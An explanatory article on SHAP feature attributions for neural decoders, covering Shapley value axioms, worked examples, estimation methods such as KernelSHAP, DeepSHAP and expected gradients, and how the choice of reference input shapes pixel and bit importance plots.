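# SHAP attributions on neural decoders: what pixel- and bit-importance plots can and cannot show about a model's reasoning

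## What is a neural decoder, and what does an importance plot display?

A neural decoder is a neural network that maps a code or a set of measurements to what it represents. The output may be a reconstruction, such as an image, or a class, such as the name of the digit in an image. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides one number in a network's output among the network's inputs. Researchers usually draw the resulting shares as a heat map over pixels or a bar chart over bits. A bright pixel or tall bar shows that SHAP assigned that input a large share of the number, which does not by itself show that the network relied on the input.

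Decoding is most literal in quantum computing, where a decoder works out how to correct errors in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Qubits constantly pick up errors, so an error-correcting code spreads one protected "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly runs parity checks on them. Each check produces a syndrome bit, which signals an error without revealing the protected data. In a small version of the widely used surface code, nine data qubits come with eight checks, so three rounds of checking yield 24 syndrome bits. From these, the decoder must infer which of four corrections, including doing nothing, restores the logical qubit. *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (Yan, Li and Du, 2026) reduces the task to a yes-or-no question about logical failure, and four of the five network designs it compares output a single answer.

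A code can also be a compressed picture. In *Probabilistic image generation conditioned on an optical latent code*, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026) compress a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit into 16 bits. Light carrying the image passes through a trained optical layer, a camera records the brightness in a 4 × 4 grid of cells, and a threshold turns each cell into a 0 or a 1. An optical network identifies the digit from those 16 bits correctly 81.9% of the time. A separate network takes the same bits plus some random noise and generates an image of a digit. The 10,000 test images produced only 1,822 distinct codes, so this network generates one of many images that fit the code and cannot reliably recover the original.

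Brain recordings are a third kind of input. *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026) describes a network that turns functional MRI scans into a list of numbers. One decoder uses these numbers to reconstruct the picture a volunteer was looking at, and another uses them to write a caption for it. *BrainJanus* (2026) uses a single model for both tasks. Some brain decoders are only partly neural networks. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) used linear models to predict a language model's features from brain activity, then searched for text whose features matched.

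SHAP divides one output number at a time among the inputs, so a decoder that outputs a reconstruction usually has many more SHAP values than one that outputs a class. With 16 input bits, a decoder that scores ten digits has 160 SHAP values per code. A decoder that outputs a 784-pixel image has 12,544, and somebody has to decide which of them to look at. Quantum decoders can output either a class or a reconstruction. The graph neural network that Yan and colleagues test passes messages between the checks and the qubits they touch. It returns one probability per data qubit, so it reconstructs where the errors occurred.

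### The Shapley value

An attribution divides a single model output among the input features, assigning each feature a number. Many attribution methods exist, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from their survey that none is free of assumptions. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They based it on a method from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley developed in the early 1950s for sharing the proceeds of joint work among people who contributed unequally.

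A game in this sense has a set N of n players. Any subset S of the players is a coalition, and a function v gives the payoff v(S) that the coalition would earn on its own. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), summed over every S ⊆ N ∖ {i}

Here φᵢ is player i's share. N ∖ {i} is the set of all players except i, so the sum runs over all coalitions that leave i out, including the empty one. |S| is the number of players in S, and the exclamation mark is the factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is what i adds by joining S.

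Suppose the players enter a room one at a time in random order. The fraction in front is the probability that i arrives to find exactly the members of S inside. With three players, i finds an empty room a third of the time, both of the others a third of the time, and each particular one of them alone a sixth of the time. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what i adds on arrival, over all possible orders.

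In SHAP, the players are input features, and the payoff is the network's output when only the coalition's features are present. A network cannot run with inputs missing, so the value function v must replace the absent features with other values. These usually come from a set of reference inputs called the background data, and the choice of background data changes the attributions.

Take a decoder with two syndrome bits whose output is the probability of a logical failure. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

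| Bits present | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 |
| bit 1 | 0.30 |
| bit 2 | 0.50 |
| both | 0.90 |

If bit 1 comes first, it adds 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 to the output. If it comes second, it adds 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. Bit 2 adds 0.40 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.50. The two values sum to 0.80, the difference between the starting output of 0.10 and the final output of 0.90.

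That last fact holds in every game. The shares always add up to the full payoff minus the payoff of the empty coalition, a property called efficiency. The Shapley value also satisfies three other axioms. Symmetry gives equal shares to two players who add the same amount to every coalition. The null player axiom gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Linearity applies to games built from other games. For example, if a decoder's output is the average of two networks' outputs, each bit's share is the average of its shares in the two networks.

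Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies all four axioms. The proof, as Sarpong and Commey sketch it, uses the fact that every game is a weighted sum of elementary games. Each elementary game has value 1 if every member of a certain team is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the team add nothing, so they get zero. The members are interchangeable and their shares must sum to 1, so they get equal shares. By linearity, each player's share in the original game is the weighted sum of that player's shares in the elementary games.

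The two-bit decoder's output can be decomposed in the same way. Bit 1 alone adds 0.20 to the starting 0.10, bit 2 alone adds 0.40, and having both adds a further 0.20, called an interaction. The axioms split this interaction equally between the bits, however the network combines them. If the single-bit outputs in the table were instead 0.40 for bit 1 and 0.60 for bit 2, with the other two rows unchanged, there would be no interaction, because each bit would add the same amount whether it came first or second. The shares would still be 0.30 and 0.50, so the two decoders would produce the same bar chart even though they combine their inputs differently.

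Lundberg and Lee state a version of the uniqueness result, with slightly different axioms, for explanations that consist of a base value plus one term per feature. The base value is the expected output when no feature is known, and the terms sum to the difference between it and the actual output. Computing the terms exactly takes a lot of computation, since a 16-bit code has 65,536 coalitions and a 24-bit syndrome has nearly 17 million, so for most networks the plotted numbers are estimates.

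### From numbers to pictures

For images, the SHAP library colours the pixels. Red pixels raise the chosen output and blue ones lower it, and the values sum to the difference between the current output and its average over the background data, according to the library's guide as quoted in *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification*. Each output gets its own map. SHAP's *Front Page DeepExplainer MNIST Example* shows five handwritten digits with ten maps each, one for each possible digit, all measured against 100 background images. The plotting function takes one array of values per output, according to SHAP's reference page, so a decoder that outputs a 784-pixel image would need 784 maps per code. Blank pixels can matter too. In the guide's picture of a zero, the blank middle is important, presumably because a stroke there would count against a zero.

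An importance plot omits some of the information in the SHAP values. In a copy of the plotting code hosted by Snyk, a software-security company, the routine adds up each pixel's values over the colour channels, then sets the colour scale separately for each image at the 99.9th percentile of the absolute values. A pixel with +0.2 in its red channel and −0.2 in its blue channel therefore appears blank, and the same shade of red can stand for 0.3 in one row of a figure and 0.003 in the next.

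When a decoder outputs images, a heat map over pixels can be ambiguous. It may show how one output is divided among the input pixels, or it may show one input bit's share in each output pixel. Both can look like a digit in red and blue. In the second kind, each pixel's colour comes from a separate game with a different payoff, so the colours don't divide a single total among the pixels.

Bit importance can be shown in a *bar plot*, and SHAP's manual page describes two main versions. A local bar plot covers one input, and the sign of each bar shows whether that bit pushes the output up or down. A global bar plot covers many inputs, and each bar is the mean absolute SHAP value of a feature, which is its average size ignoring sign. Both versions show at most ten bars unless the user raises the limit, which is too few for even the 24-bit syndrome.

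The global version is compact, but it hides the sign of each SHAP value and how the values vary between inputs. A bit that raises the output by 0.2 on every input gets the same bar as one that raises it by 0.2 half the time and lowers it by 0.2 the other half. Rare events are represented even less well. Suppose bit A has a SHAP value of 0.1 on each of 1,000 inputs, while bit B has 0.9 on 20 of them and zero on the rest. Bit A's bar is 0.1 long and bit B's is 0.018, though on those 20 inputs bit B accounts for nearly the whole output. This is a concern when plotting syndrome bits, since a check that catches an uncommon error may be decisive on the few occasions when it fires. The documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot* describes this bias towards broad average impact and suggests sorting by the largest absolute value instead. A beeswarm plot also shows one dot per input, placed by SHAP value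 and coloured by the feature's own value, so signs and outliers remain visible.

Neither kind of bar can show interactions. *FINCH* (2025) raises the related problem of correlated features, whose combined influence may be assigned to one of them or split between them, which can create misleading differences between plots. *φ-Table* (2025) adds that the usual global report ranks features by magnitude without stating direction, uncertainty, stability or how faithfully the scores describe the model.

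### Four readings of a plot

Suppose bit 7 has the tallest bar. By the definition of SHAP, this means the method assigned bit 7 the largest share of the credit. A reader needs an argument or further evidence to conclude that the network's output depends on bit 7 (use), that bit 7 carries information about the right answer (informativeness), or that bit 7 plays a leading part in the steps of the computation (mechanism).

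Credit is the share of the output that a method assigns to a feature, given the method's value function and background data. A toy function from Sarpong and Commey shows how credit depends on the reference input. The function multiplies two bits, so its output is 1 only when both are 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1). If absent bits count as 0, each bit gets ½. If the reference input is (1, 0) instead, bit 1 gets 0 and bit 2 gets 1. Both answers are correct for the same function because each compares (1, 1) with a different reference input.

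A network uses a feature if changing the feature changes the output for some inputs. In the toy function with reference (1, 0), bit 1 has zero credit, yet flipping it changes the output from 1 to 0. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who may want to know how a change in blood pressure would alter a predicted diagnosis. A SHAP value for blood pressure is not enough by itself to answer that question. Even scores collected over a whole dataset can fail to show that a function depends on a feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function, over data lying on a ring, that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every data point.

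An exactly computed non-zero SHAP value shows that the network uses an input, at least with the most common value function, which fills in absent features without regard to the ones present. Under that rule, an input the network ignores is a null player and gets exactly zero. The guarantee fails under a conditional rule, which averages over only those inputs that agree with the present features. Suppose a network reads only bit 2, in data where bit 1 always equals bit 2. Knowing bit 1 is then as good as knowing bit 2, so bit 1 gets half the credit even though the network never reads it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice of rule depends on the purpose. The common rule suits explaining why a model made its prediction, while the conditional rule can do better for a scientist who wants to find the real causes behind the data.

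A feature is informative if it is statistically related to the target, whatever the network does. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the smallest example of a feature that gets credit without being informative. A signal s reaches the decoder mixed with a disturbance d, so that x₁ = s + d, and a second input records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The decoder computes x₁ − x₂ and recovers s perfectly. Suppose s is 1, d is 3, and both average zero in the background data. The SHAP values under the common rule are then +4 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, so x₂ gets a bar three times as long as the output even though it is independent of the signal.

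Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) list SHAP, with either value function, among the many methods that assign importance to such variables. They give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model needs the patient's age to correct for it. They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all, because a real change in the disturbance changes both inputs and leaves the output the same. That is a fair point about real disturbances, but an engineer who alters x₂ alone will see the output change, and this is the sense of use that matters when a single sensor or check goes wrong. The reverse is also common. If two bits always agree, both are informative, but a network may use only one of them.

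A network's mechanism is the series of steps that turns its inputs into an output. For two bits, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ multiplies the bits together and (x₁ − x₂)² squares their difference, but both equal 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. Because the outputs match on all four possible inputs, every coalition has the same payoff in both formulas, and their exact SHAP values are identical. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes attribution methods in general as explaining decisions by sensitivity or importance and leaving out the internal computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise distinguish input attribution from the study of mechanisms, which examines a network's internal representations and tests proposed circuits causally. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) uses correlations between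 the SHAP scores of individual bits to study a quantum decoder's "inner decision logic", but inferring the mechanism requires evidence beyond the scores.

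## How are SHAP values computed for a neural network?

An exact SHAP calculation runs the network on every coalition of inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ coalitions. A 12-bit code has 4,096 coalitions, and a small digit image with 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶. Each coalition needs a separate run for every background input, so a 12-bit decoder with 100 background inputs takes 409,600 runs. That is practical for a small network, but no computer could finish the calculation for the digit image.

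*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) reviews 24 algorithms, most of which are designed to avoid the full calculation. Some treat the network as a black box and sample coalitions at random, so their estimates are noisy but approach the correct values as the number of samples grows. Others use the network's layers and weights, which makes them much faster, but their estimates can be wrong in the same way every time.

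A single neuron, f = ReLU(2a + b − 2), can show the difference. Here a and b are bits, and ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is (1, 1), and an absent bit takes its value from the reference input (0, 0).

| Bits present | 2a + b − 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Neither bit alone changes the output, so the exact SHAP values are 1/2 each, even though the weight on a is twice the weight on b. The earlier function that multiplied two bits had the same SHAP values.

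### Sampling orders of arrival

The simplest method estimates SHAP values from a random sample of feature orders instead of all of them. It runs the network on a background input, in which all features count as absent, then switches the features to their actual values one at a time in random order. After each switch, it runs the network again and credits the change in output to the feature just switched. It repeats this with new orders and background inputs, and averages each feature's credits to get the estimate. One order takes n + 1 runs for n features, or 785 for the digit image. Each run returns all of a decoder's outputs, so the same runs are enough to estimate SHAP values for all ten digit scores or all 784 pixels of a reconstruction.

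In the ReLU example, each order gives the whole credit of 1 to whichever bit comes last. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the exact value, is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. The method requires no assumptions about how the network works, and its estimates are unbiased, meaning they equal the exact value on average.

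A common check on SHAP values is that they sum to the total change in output, as efficiency requires. Values computed from a single order always pass this check, even though in the example they credit the whole change to one of the two bits.

Running each order backwards as well as forwards reduces the noise with little extra computation. In the example, one order and its reverse give exactly 1/2 and 1/2. An order and its reverse also give exact values whenever features interact only in pairs, because each feature in a pair comes second in exactly one of the two orders. Chen and colleagues cite research in which this method converged nearly as fast as the best of several more complex schemes.

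Another refinement uses more runs on the features whose credits vary most from order to order. Chen and colleagues tested such adaptive methods on tree-based models, for which a fast algorithm computes the exact values for comparison. The adaptive methods converged fastest on a dataset with 280 features. Adding 100 irrelevant features to a dataset with only ten slowed convergence, but it slowed the adaptive methods least. Digit images also contain many irrelevant features, since the pixels around the border are blank in almost every image.

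### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression can find the same values. Their method, KernelSHAP, runs the network on a collection of coalitions and fits an additive model to the outputs. The model consists of a base value φ₀ plus one number φᵢ for each feature present. The fit chooses the numbers that minimise

Σ π(S) × ( v(S) − φ₀ − Σᵢ∈S φᵢ )²

where v(S) is the output when only coalition S is present. The weight on each coalition is

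π(S) = (n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) )

and C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. For the empty and full coalitions the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, so the fit has to match those two outputs exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the regression includes every coalition, the fitted φᵢ are the Shapley values.

The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With 12 bits, a coalition of one or 11 bits has weight 1/12, and a coalition of six has weight 1/3,024. A coalition of one shows the effect of that bit alone, and a coalition of 11 shows what the missing bit would add to all the others. Each of the 924 coalitions of six gives less information about any particular bit.

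In the ReLU example, the infinite weights force φ₀ = 0 and φₐ + φ_b = 1. Both single-bit outputs are 0, so the regression minimises φₐ² + φ_b² under that constraint, which gives φₐ = φ_b = 1/2. The fitted model predicts 1/2 for a alone, but the neuron outputs 0. This misfit arises because an additive model cannot represent an interaction, not because of estimation error, so it remains even when the regression includes every coalition.

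With more inputs, KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their weights and fits the regression to the sample. Lundberg and Lee found that this needed fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods for the same accuracy. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) recommends pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the set of features it leaves out. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this paired version converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. The estimates can be slightly biased in small samples, but the bias vanishes as the sample grows. Some versions also penalise non-zero values in the regression, which reduces noise but introduces another bias, since it can erase small but real contributions.

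The number of coalitions KernelSHAP needs grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that, for outputs within a fixed range, a sample size proportional to n(log n)⁴ is enough for KernelSHAP's error to follow its usual pattern of decline. The paper doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so a user can't calculate from this result how many coalitions a particular image needs.

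KernelSHAP can produce very inaccurate attributions when it samples too few coalitions. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) tested it on networks that predict physical fields such as fluid flow, allowing two runs per input or 1,024 runs, whichever was greater. On a one-dimensional flow problem with 64 inputs and 1,024 runs, the median error was 0.049, on a scale where a blank map scores 1. With 1,024 inputs and 2,048 runs, the median error was 28, and the estimates had almost no correlation with the reference values. The likely cause is that so few coalitions barely determine 1,024 unknowns, so the regression turns small differences in output into very large changes in the attributions. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for their digit images, or about 64 per pixel.

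For small codes, the sampling error can be eliminated. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes never drawing the same coalition twice, so the variance reaches zero once every coalition has been sampled. For a 12-bit decoder, that takes 4,096 coalitions. Before that point, standard statistics for finite populations can estimate the remaining uncertainty.

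Newer estimators are more accurate for the same number of runs. *ShapleyOG* (2026) compares several on an image classifier whose input it divides into 14 regions, which have 16,384 coalitions. Doubling the budget from 4,096 to 8,192 runs made the lowest error among them nearly 50 times smaller, whereas with plain random sampling it would only have halved the squared error.

### DeepSHAP

Even an efficient sampler needs hundreds or thousands of runs of the network per input. DeepSHAP replaces most of them with calculations on the network's weights. It builds on DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*), a method designed to fix a weakness of gradients. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, so it is zero when a neuron's output has levelled off, even for the inputs that brought the neuron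 to that level. DeepLIFT instead compares the network's response to the input with its response to a reference input, which may be far from the original. The calculation has four steps.

1. Run the network on the input and on the reference, and record the difference Δ at every neuron.
2. Assign a multiplier to each step of the computation, equal to the contribution per unit of difference. In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. For an activation function such as ReLU, it is the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input, Δy/Δx. This is the rescale rule.
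3. Combine the multipliers backwards from the output, multiplying along each path and adding over paths. If inputs xᵢ feed neurons yⱼ, which feed an output z, the chain rule is m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) × m(yⱼ, z).
4. Multiply each input's final multiplier by that input's difference from the reference.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that steps 2 and 3 amount to backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, with Δy/Δx in place of each activation function's slope. A DeepLIFT attribution therefore takes about as much computation as a gradient.

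Lundberg and Lee turned this into DeepSHAP by deriving each multiplier from the SHAP values of one small component of the network. For a linear layer, the multipliers are the weights, as before. An activation function has only one input, which receives all the credit, so the multiplier is again Δy/Δx. The two methods differ on components such as max pooling, which outputs the largest of several inputs. Lundberg and Lee worked out exact Shapley values for max pooling.

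The original DeepSHAP used a single reference, the average input. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the right procedure is to compute attributions against each background input separately and then average them. For example, suppose the input to a single ReLU is 1 and the background inputs are −1 and 1. Against the average background input, 0, the input gets an attribution of 1. Against −1 and 1 separately, it gets 1 and 0, which average to 1/2. The correct attribution is 1/2, because the ReLU outputs 1 for the input and 1/2 on average for the background inputs. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also rejects the single average for non-linear models.

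Averaging over background images multiplies the computation, and so does the number of outputs, because each output needs its own backward pass. With 100 background images, explaining ten digit scores takes 1,000 backward passes per image, and explaining a decoder that reconstructs 784 pixels takes 78,400.

In the ReLU example, the rescale rule gives a different answer from the exact one. Between the reference and the input, 2a + b − 2 rises from −2 to 1, a change of 3, and the output rises from 0 to 1. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore 1/3. Multiplying it by the weights gives a credit of 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 to a and 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 to b.

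In effect, the rule replaces the ReLU with a straight line, which turns the neuron into (2a + b)/3. This linear function matches the neuron at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but it outputs 2/3 when only a is 1 and 1/3 when only b is 1, while the neuron outputs 0 in both cases. DeepSHAP's values of 2/3 and 1/3 are the exact SHAP values of the linear function, not of the neuron. The neuron's exact SHAP values also sum to 1, so checking the sum cannot detect the error. The sum depends only on the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the two functions agree.

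The error can also give important inputs a value of 0. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (Li and Cui, 2019) gives the example of a ReLU with weights 1, 2 and 3, bias −1 and inputs −1, 2 and −1, with a reference of all zeros. Its output is 0 because the negative inputs cancel the positive one. Averaging over the six orders in which the inputs can be added gives SHAP values of −1/6, 4/3 and −7/6. The second input has a positive value because it would activate the neuron by itself. The rescale rule gives all three inputs 0 because the output is the same as for the reference. Both sets of values again pass the sum check.

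Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers. Given 5 and 3, with zeros as the reference, the rescale rule assigns all the credit to the 3, although the output would be 0 without the 5. They proposed an alternative rule, RevealCancel, which treats a neuron's positive inputs as one player and its negative inputs as another, and computes Shapley values for the two. This splits the credit equally between the 5 and the 3. It doesn't help with ReLU(2a + b − 2), where both inputs push in the same direction and so belong to the same player. The rule divides that player's credit in proportion to the weights, which gives 2/3 and 1/3 again.

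In a deep network, the chain rule carries such errors from layer to layer. Li and Cui call a similar layer-by-layer method "only a crude approximation" for deep networks, because it assumes that neurons in a layer activate independently. DeepSHAP assumes that input features are independent and that the network is close to linear between the reference and the input. The effect of these assumptions varies between networks, but a 12-bit decoder is small enough that researchers can compute the exact SHAP values and compare them with DeepSHAP's estimates.

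### GradientSHAP and expected gradients

Expected gradients, the method behind GradientSHAP, is another way to use the network's internals. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, developed it from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from one reference to the input. With a black reference image, integrated gradients can never give credit to black pixels, because they don't differ from the reference. Expected gradients averages over many references:

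φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′)

For each sample, the method draws a background input x′ and a number α between 0 and 1, which sets a point on the line from x′ to the input x. It computes the gradient at that point and multiplies it by the difference between x and x′. Each sample requires a forward pass and a backward pass for each output. The version of GradientSHAP in Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, also adds random noise to the input. Captum's documentation says the method assumes that features are independent and that their effects combine additively.

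In the ReLU example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both bits equal α at each point. The neuron is off until 3α exceeds 2. It is on for the last third of the line, where the gradient is 2 for a and 1 for b. The average gradients over the whole line are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, which match the rescale rule's results. The two methods always agree for a single neuron and a single reference, because the average slope along the line is Δy/Δx, but they can differ in deeper networks.

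Integrated gradients gives exact values of a different quantity, the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players. It divides each feature into tiny pieces and adds the pieces of all the features at the same rate. SHAP's documentation describes the results as "a bit different from SHAP values". The extension makes sense for a continuous quantity such as temperature. It is harder to defend for a syndrome bit, which is always 0 or 1, because the network's behaviour at values in between may have no bearing on its behaviour with real syndromes.

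Gradient methods also fail on hard decisions, where a threshold turns the network's prediction into a yes-or-no output. Such an output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero everywhere else. When Stiller and colleagues thresholded their networks' predictions, integrated gradients gave zero to every input on every test. To explain a decoder that outputs definite bits, one would have to apply the method to the underlying probability instead.

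### Which errors shrink with more samples

The estimates of a's credit in the ReLU example illustrate the two kinds of error. The exact value is 0.5, and the ranges are plus or minus one standard error.

| Method | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling orders | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.500 ± 0.005 |
| Expected gradients | 0.67 ± 0.09 | 0.667 ± 0.009 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.67 | 0.67 |

As the number of samples grows, the first method gets closer to the true value, while expected gradients gets closer to 2/3. DeepSHAP has no sampling step once the background data are fixed, so it returns 2/3 every time. Chen and colleagues therefore class it as biased but free of variance. A larger random set of background inputs makes DeepSHAP's average over the data more precise, but each background input still contributes a linearisation error, and these errors are not guaranteed to cancel.

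Stable results are therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Repeating a KernelSHAP calculation with a different random seed shows how noisy its bars are, and a user who sees them change can draw more coalitions. DeepSHAP produces identical bars each time, so repeating it doesn't reveal any error. The sum check is of little use for either method, since KernelSHAP satisfies it by construction. It is slightly more useful for expected gradients, where a wrong total reveals a shortage of samples. In the example, the credits from one sample sum to either 0 or 3 instead of 1. With enough samples the total approaches 1, and the check can't detect the remaining error. A better test is to compare the fast method, on a few inputs, with a long run of a sampling method that uses the same background data.

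### Grouping pixels into regions

An image has too many pixels for most sampling budgets, so many tools treat each region of pixels as one player. Dividing a 28 × 28 digit into a 4 × 4 grid gives 16 regions of 49 pixels each. As with a 16-bit code, 16 players are few enough for an exact calculation. However, the method assigns one number to each region, so it cannot show which pixels within the region mattered.

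Grouping pixels into regions also changes how credit is divided. Suppose the output is 1 when three pixels are all present and 0 otherwise. As separate players, the pixels get 1/3 each. If two of them form a region, that region and the third pixel get 1/2 each because both are essential, so the pair's joint credit falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Both divisions are correct, and drawing more samples would not remove the difference. Two maps of the same image can therefore differ only because their regions have different boundaries.

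The SHAP library groups pixels by default. Its current image example, *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer*, passes a classifier and an image masker to the library's general explainer, which uses the Partition method. This method splits the image into smaller and smaller regions and measures how the output changes when regions are hidden. The example fills hidden regions by inpainting, which extends the surrounding colours into the gap, but blurring is an alternative. The example recommends 300 to 500 runs of the network.

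For a typical input of 224 × 224 pixels, 500 runs is about one for every hundred pixels. If the runs end before every region has been split into single pixels, the method divides each remaining region's credit equally among its pixels. Extra runs therefore make the map finer as well as more accurate. A user who wants DeepSHAP or expected gradients has to choose the library's DeepExplainer or GradientExplainer explicitly. The library can draw all the results with the same plotting function, so a reader can't tell from a red and blue heat map alone which method produced it.

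### Networks trained to predict SHAP values

If every input to a decoder must be explained, training a second network, called an explainer, to output SHAP values may take less computation than repeated sampling. FastSHAP, the best-known such method, uses KernelSHAP's regression as a training objective. For each training example, it draws a random coalition, runs the original network on it, and adjusts the explainer so that the predicted values of the coalition's members sum to the result. An explainer that minimised the error in this sum for every input would output exact SHAP values. In practice, training doesn't reach that minimum, and different training runs give different explainers. FastSHAP also spreads any gap in the total evenly over the features, so its values pass the sum check even when they are inaccurate.

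Once trained, the explainer produces an explanation in a single pass. The user can no longer reduce the error by computing for longer on an important input, because the error now comes from the explainer's weights. Reducing it takes more training or a better explainer.

Stiller and colleagues extended FastSHAP to networks that output a whole field, a task much like reconstruction. Their explainer takes the input and a marker for one output point, and returns a map of how the input contributed to that point. For the heat equation, the maps closely matched the correct ones given by a formula. On the flow problem with 1,024 inputs, the explainer's error was 0.48, compared with 28 for KernelSHAP. With 64 inputs, KernelSHAP was more accurate, with an error of 0.049 compared with the explainer's 0.100. Integrated gradients was more accurate than the explainer at both sizes because the network's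 response on this problem was close to additive.

Training takes so much computation that, by Stiller and colleagues' count, it yields a net saving only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the problem and the sampling method being replaced. They acknowledge that few people outside industry need so many explanations of an unchanged model. Training is even harder to justify for someone who wants a map for every output point. Their experiments gave the sampling methods a separate set of model runs for each point, but one run on a masked input returns the whole output field, so the same runs could be used for all the points.

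For image classifiers, *SALVAGE* (Naouar, Raum and colleagues, 2025) trains the explainer on a different target. The explainer gives each image patch one score for being visible and another for being hidden, and training adjusts the scores until their total, converted into probabilities, matches the classifier's prediction on masked images. A patch's attribution is the difference between its two scores. In the paper's tests on four image datasets, this method outperformed explainers that predict SHAP values directly. However, the proof that a perfectly trained explainer returns exact Shapley values applies to FastSHAP's squared error and does not carry over to the new objective. The researchers first fine-tuned the classifier on masked images for 50 passes through the data, then trained the explainer for about 18,000 steps with 32 masks per image.

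SHAP values can also be computed faster by replacing the network being explained with a substitute. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) trains a substitute whose mathematical structure allows exact Shapley values to be computed without listing every coalition. On regression tasks with tabular data, this was 25 to 1,000 times faster than sampling at similar accuracy. The values are exact only for the substitute, so any difference between it and the original network becomes an error in the explanation.

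Learned explainers have a similar problem. Naouar and colleagues point out that the explainer and the classifier are separate models, and nothing guarantees that they agree, especially on data unlike the training set. They therefore discard the classifier and make the prediction by adding up the explainer's own scores. The map and the prediction then always agree, but accuracy drops slightly, and the map explains the new model rather than the original classifier.

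## What does it mean for a pixel or a bit to be absent?

A pixel or bit is absent when the method has replaced its real value, using a rule set by the value function. Let x be the input to explain, S the coalition of features that keep their real values, and S̄ the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey set out three standard rules.

The single-reference rule takes the absent features from one fixed input x′:

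v(S) = f(x_S, x′_S̄)

The interventional rule does the same with every background input X′ and averages the outputs:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X′_S̄) ]

The conditional rule averages the output over only those inputs that agree with x on the present features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The interventional rule is the common one, and KernelSHAP uses it. It always agrees with the conditional rule when the features are independent, but pixels and syndrome bits rarely are.

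### One reference input

As with integrated gradients, a feature that matches the reference gets a SHAP value of zero. If the reference is black, this applies to every black pixel, so the map cannot show that the blank middle of a handwritten 0 helps to distinguish it from an 8.

With a linear score, each pixel's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the reference, so the effect of the reference is easy to calculate. Suppose the centre pixel has a weight of −2 in the score for "zero", and brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The centre pixel is black in the image being explained.

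| Reference | Centre pixel in the reference | SHAP value of the black centre |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mean of the dataset | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| White image | 1 | 2 |

Blurring barely changes a flat region, so a blurred reference moves credit towards edges and fine detail. With the dataset mean as the reference, a pixel gets credit for being unusually bright or dark for its position, and the border pixels, which are blank in nearly every digit, still get almost none. A white reference has the opposite problem to a black one, because it gives white strokes zero credit.

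Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, treat each such map as explaining why the network gave this output rather than the one it gives for the reference. The right reference therefore depends on which comparison matters to the user. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant. If the reference has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

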